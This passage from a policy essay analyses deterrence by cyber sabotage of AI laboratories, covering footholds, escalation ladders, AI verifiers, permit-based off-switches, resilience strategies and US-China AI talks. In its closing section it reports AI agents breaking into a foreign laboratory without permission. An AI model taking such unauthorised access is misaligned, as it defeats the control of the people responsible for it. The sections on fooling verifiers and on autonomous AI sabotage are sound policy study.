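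A war that began for other reasons could also lead to attacks on AI laboratories. Mueller points out that if the United States and China fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) argues that cyber capabilities create new ways for a crisis between great powers to become a conventional war. If American engineers found Chinese intruders in a laboratory that also served the US Navy during a confrontation over Taiwan, American commanders would have to consider whether China was about to use that access to begin an invasion, even though the intruders might have entered years earlier to prevent an intelligence recursion.

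## Can the threat be made safer, or replaced?

Standing access is dangerous because one government keeps intruders hidden in another's computers. A reform therefore helps if it reduces the number of hidden intruders governments need, or makes the remaining ones less alarming to find and less likely to act in haste. Some proposals keep the threat of sabotage but try to make it safer. Others would drop the threat and have states make their AI projects hard to attack.

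### A clearer escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to "clarify the escalation ladder", as nuclear rivals once mapped the steps to a launch, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage. Their example ladder puts stealing a model's weights on the same rung as secretly degrading a training run, one step above espionage. An agency that copies the weights and leaves the machines alone may well think it is only spying, while a victim using this ladder would call it sabotage. It would be useful for governments to agree on how to classify such a theft before one happens.

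However, a ladder ranks intruders' actions, and a newly discovered intruder may not have done anything yet. Governments could also agree to judge intruders by their location, for instance by treating someone in the cooling controls as preparing sabotage and someone who can only read logs as a spy. Spies would then have a reason to stay out of the cooling controls. None of this reduces the need for footholds, because a state that advertises covert sabotage as its first response has to be able to carry it out.

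The 2025 paper also suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and stopping chip smuggling, so that fewer reckless governments would have large AI projects. Neither measure affects what happens inside a laboratory's network.

### Agreed vulnerability

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, so both agreed to stay exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar "formal understandings" against fortifying large data centres. They think fortification would be extraordinarily expensive and unwise anyway, but warn that even a rumour of it could frighten a rival.

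This could work for construction, because satellites can detect a state digging a huge hole for a data centre, much as they could detect the large radars that missile defence needed. But to check whether a laboratory has improved its computer security, a rival would have to keep hackers in the laboratory's network or read its security plans, from which the rival could also learn how to break in.

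Weak computer security also exposes AI models to terrorists and other rogue actors, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for developers to protect against them. A laboratory could in principle aim for defences that stop criminals but not the best state hackers. But anyone who finds a flaw left open for one government can use it, and AI is making skilled hacking cheaper.

If states agreed to leave their laboratories penetrable, footholds would last longer and the states holding them would feel less pressure to use them early. A state might also wait longer before breaking in, because it could expect to succeed later. But the agreement would make it normal for rivals to be in each other's networks. An agreement only not to bury or armour laboratories would avoid this, but it would preserve the threat of missile strikes, which cyber sabotage is supposed to make unnecessary.

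### Inspection by AI

A state that could inspect its rival's data centres would have less need to spy on them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. For data centres they suggest AI verifiers, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. The verifiers would read the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating destabilising models. This is meant to protect trade secrets, which a human inspector would learn and could not be made to forget.

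A verifier that gives a yes-or-no verdict once a week releases at most 52 bits of information a year. A large model consists of many billions of numbers, so the verifier could not smuggle it out if the verdict were the only thing that could leave the building. The host would have to be sure of that, because installing a foreign program with permission to read everything gives the inspecting state a foothold in its systems. The inspecting state would worry that the host had altered the verifier or was showing it a harmless imitation of the real work. Both would have to trust the same software and the chips it ran on.

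*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) finds the same difficulty in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the visits also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. He adds that better AI analysis does not remove this problem, since a tool that finds more cheating in a set of records can also infer more secrets from them.

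He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter undetected, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match. The agreement would be meant to give warning of large runs and would set no limit on their size.

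Warning would replace some espionage, but it would replace access for sabotage only if it came early. In the earlier timing example, a state needed 2 months to notice a six-month recursion and 12 to prepare an attack. If its rival declared the work on the day it began, the attack would still come 6 months after the recursion ended. If the rival declared it 9 months in advance, the state could start from nothing and be ready 3 months before the recursion ended. A rival planning to dominate the world would be unlikely to give that much notice. Daley says a leader would have no incentive to join if it expected a lasting and decisive advantage.

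### How an off-switch could replace a foothold

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that states can gather information alone, by espionage, or together, by verification. States can likewise disable a project alone, by sabotage, or together, by "joint off-switches". Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain how such a switch would work, but one can be sketched.

Suppose the chips in every large training cluster ran only with current permits from both Washington and Beijing, and each permit expired after a week. If China stopped issuing permits to an American cluster, the cluster would shut down within a week, without China having to hack into it. Each government would need to be able to do this alone, because a state determined to race would refuse to agree to a shutdown of its own clusters.

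The switch would avoid several problems of a foothold. Its owner could reveal the switch without losing it, and the two governments could test it every year in front of witnesses. Nobody would have to guess what it was for. Routine security work would not remove it, so there would be little pressure to use it early. In the first strike-or-wait example, attacking was the better choice once a state's chance of losing access passed about 5%. If the chance of losing the switch were 1%, the expected harm from waiting would be 1.6 and the expected saving about 8, so the state should wait.

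The country hosting the cluster could still remove the switch. If the hardware had a reliable tamper alarm, removing the switch would be an unmistakable event, like expelling inspectors. The gradual automation of research may never produce such a clear signal. The other state would then need another way to stop the project if the switch were removed, so a cautious government might keep a few footholds in reserve.

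Both sides would have to declare all their large clusters and let each other check for hidden ones, since a state racing to build superintelligence would otherwise use chips without the switch. Each would have to let the other decide whether its most valuable computers could run. They would need to be confident that no third country, criminal or AI could forge or block a permit. They would also need rules for withholding permits, or either could shut down the other's AI industry during a dispute over tariffs.

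One safeguard would be to make any shutdown stop both countries' clusters. But the state behind in the race would lose less, so it would still be tempted to trigger one. Limiting each shutdown to, say, 30 days would reduce the damage from misuse, but would also weaken protection against a real bid for dominance.

Governments able to agree on all this might instead be able to agree not to build superintelligence, but they would still need a way to enforce that agreement, and an off-switch could help.

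### Would threats bring inspectors in or keep them out?

Proponents argue that the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept such intrusive measures. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it provides the leverage to demand inspections, and that states will break their treaties without the threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They doubt that states will rush to adopt verification without a strong cause, which fear of sabotage would supply. A government that expected its rivals to crash any suspicious data centre would have good reason to show them when a data centre was only being used to answer customers' questions.

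Footholds could also ruin the negotiations. If the United States proposed to put inspection software in Chinese laboratories a month after Chinese engineers had found an American implant there, Chinese opponents of the deal would say that the inspectors were coming to complete the infiltration, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

This objection goes too far if it means that verification requires friendship. The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still agreed on arms limits they could check. But an inspected state does need confidence that inspection won't make it easier to attack. Counting missiles doesn't give an inspector a way to disable them. Software that can read a training cluster's commands is much closer to being able to change them, so a history of intrusions matters more here than it did for missiles.

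Hendrycks and Khoja also expect verification to "supplement" espionage and sabotage, not to replace them. A state that let inspectors in could therefore still have intruders in its network. Inspections would lower its risk of being sabotaged by mistake, but only if its rivals held back after a clean inspection. It would be fairer for rivals to remove their footholds in return for inspections, but no state can prove that it has removed its last one. A working off-switch might make this trade easier, since a state that could openly stop its rival's project would lose less by withdrawing its hackers.

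### Resilience in place of sabotage

Mazarr would abandon the threat. He argues that it isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur that needed to stop only the leading laboratory would face a much smaller task. But Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, doesn't depend on this point.

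Mazarr's proposal has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would seek the "maximum possible knowledge" of AI programmes in China and elsewhere. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also make itself harder to hurt by hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating its AI facilities, and would prepare the rest of society, including power grids and other infrastructure, to keep working through an attack. Mazarr considers this last part the most important and admits that promises alone would not overcome the mistrust between the two governments.

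Frelinger and Mueller proposed a related strategy, AGI Rideout, in April 2026. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They present this as neither a plan to win the race nor a plan to slow it. In RAND's podcast about the proposal, *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the coming years to running unmapped rapids, where the main thing is to keep the boat upright.

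They take the name from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it, so it might have to act at once in a crisis. By the late 1960s their arsenals were much more likely to survive an attack, and leaders could wait. Frelinger remarks that a nuclear power could then put off starting a war until the next day. He and Mueller want to give governments the same ability to wait in an AI crisis.

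Both proposals conflict with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja would take a state's hardening of its projects, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation that it has belligerent intentions, whereas Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller expect hardened projects to make everyone calmer. Each side can cite the Cold War, because nuclear stability depended both on cities staying vulnerable and on retaliatory weapons becoming hard to destroy. The ABM Treaty helped keep the cities vulnerable, and submarines and reinforced silos helped protect the weapons.

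The disagreement is partly about whether an AI project is more like a missile shield or a missile submarine. Protecting the project will frighten rivals if its main use is to escape retaliation, but leaving it exposed invites attack if the country needs it for its own defence. The same data centre could train both a system that defends power grids and one that finds enemy submarines, so rivals may never agree on which comparison fits.

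Hardening would reduce the number of footholds more than any MAIM measure would. States would find it harder to get in, and if they had really given up sabotage, they would have less reason to try. The main danger would come during the transition, when rivals could see that they were about to lose their access.

### If one side suddenly pulls ahead

Resilience suits the gradual progress that Mazarr expects, and he adds that his strategy would have "shock absorbers" if he turned out to be wrong. Suppose that China began a recursion and was six months from a superintelligence. The United States would have promised not to interfere, and China's laboratories would be well defended. American leaders could break the promise, but they might have no footholds left to use. They would then have to rely on the ability to retaliate after an attack, which Mazarr wants to preserve and regards as the true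 source of peace in the Cold War.

That might be enough if Fearon is right that even a superintelligence could not give its owner much confidence of escaping nuclear retaliation. But a threat to retaliate would not stop China from gaining economic dominance peacefully, or help if China lost control of the system. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures are similarly limited, because a country needs time to develop a defence against a weapon it has just discovered.

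MAIM is meant for this emergency, though it would also fail if the recursion moved faster than the saboteur could act. A rough calculation shows how the case for keeping the threat depends on the chance of a sudden lead. Suppose a decisive bid by a rival would do 1,000 units of harm, sabotage would stop half of such bids, and keeping up the threat does 20 units of harm through mistakes, retaliation and mistrust. The threat prevents an average of 500 units of harm per bid, so it is worth keeping if the chance of a bid is above 4%. If the threat itself does 100 units of harm, the chance has to be above 20%. A government that took Mazarr's view of AI progress would probably put the chance below 4%, and one that took Hendrycks and Khoja's view would put it well above 20%.

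### Spies without saboteurs

Mazarr's call for maximum knowledge brings back much of the access problem. Satellites would not be enough, so American agencies would want to be inside Chinese networks. Chinese engineers who discovered an intrusion would have only an American promise that it was for spying rather than sabotage. Both countries would also hide and disperse their facilities, so each would have to spy more aggressively to learn as much as before.

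Spying without a plan for sabotage would still be somewhat safer than spying with one. A government that lost this access would lose information but not its means of stopping a rival, so it would have no reason to attack before losing it. A laboratory that could recover quickly from sabotage would also have less to fear from an intruder. If both states kept their promises for some years, their analysts might come to think sabotage less likely. But one implant clearly built to do damage could undo that progress, and a state could prepare such implants in secret in case the agreement failed.

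### When the end of the race seems near

An agreement not to race to AGI would reduce the need for footholds more than any of these measures, if each state could tell whether the other was cheating. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, uses a game-theoretic model to examine when such an agreement could work. In the first stage, each state chooses how much to supervise its own AI industry beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. In the second, the states choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply with the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

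The stages are linked because a government that doesn't know what its companies are doing can't prove to others that it is complying. Sytsma and Moon therefore treat registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports as part of national security. These would openly provide some of the information that foreign spies gather. Whether restraint is feasible depends on the state that finds transparency harder, so the other state may benefit from helping it supervise its companies.

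Fear of catastrophe also deters some cheating, because a cheater would share in any disaster it caused. But it does not deter a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. To deter that state, its rival must be able to detect the cheating and punish it. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to carry it out.

A simplified version shows why. Let B be the gain from cheating once, d the chance of detection, L the loss from punishment in each later period, and a the chance that AGI arrives in any given period. On average (1 − a)/a periods remain after the current one, so the threat of punishment deters cheating when

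d × L × (1 − a)/a > B.

The table uses invented numbers, with B at 10, d at 50% and L at 5.

| Chance that AGI arrives in each period | Average number of periods left | Expected punishment | Does it outweigh a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 47.5 | Yes |
| 10% | 9 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Exactly equal |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 | No |

Better inspections would not change the result in the last row, because the expected punishment would be only 5 even if the rival caught every cheater. According to RAND, only measures that tie a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand may still work at that point, and states need to create them early. For example, states might agree to share the benefits of AGI among all who complied and exclude cheaters, though a cheater that had won the race might ignore the agreement.

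This result gives some support to the case for MAIM. Sabotage works by stopping the project, so it needs only enough time for one successful attack, not a long future in which to punish the cheater. States therefore have a reason to keep some means of stopping a project even under an agreement. An off-switch would let them do this without hidden access to a rival's systems, but they would have to install it while AGI still seemed far away.

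Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In Sytsma and Moon's model, however, states that both want restraint may still fail to reach it if one doubts that the other will ever open its industry to checks.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the two governments have agreed to talk. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms, except that the White House wrote of "super intelligence", according to The Straits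 Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Before the next meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and give each country a direct way to alert the other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the text would define an "incident", and whether a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion would count.

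After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This goes further than their countries' understanding of November 2024, which RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes as covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement might rule out letting an AI system decide by itself to sabotage a laboratory if both governments counted that as a major military action, but neither has publicly said that it does.

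The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention intrusions into AI laboratories. The Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the same day, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

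A channel for incidents could still help with accidental intrusions. If a company's AI agents broke into a foreign laboratory without anyone's permission, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, their government could call at once, explain what it knew and help to stop them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, has this kind of case in mind when he calls a hotline a step in the right direction. The channel would be much less useful for a foothold that a government had placed on purpose. If Chinese engineers found one and Beijing called to ask about it, American officials would have to admit to it or lie. If Beijing discovered the lie, it would have less reason to believe them when a later intrusion really was an accident.
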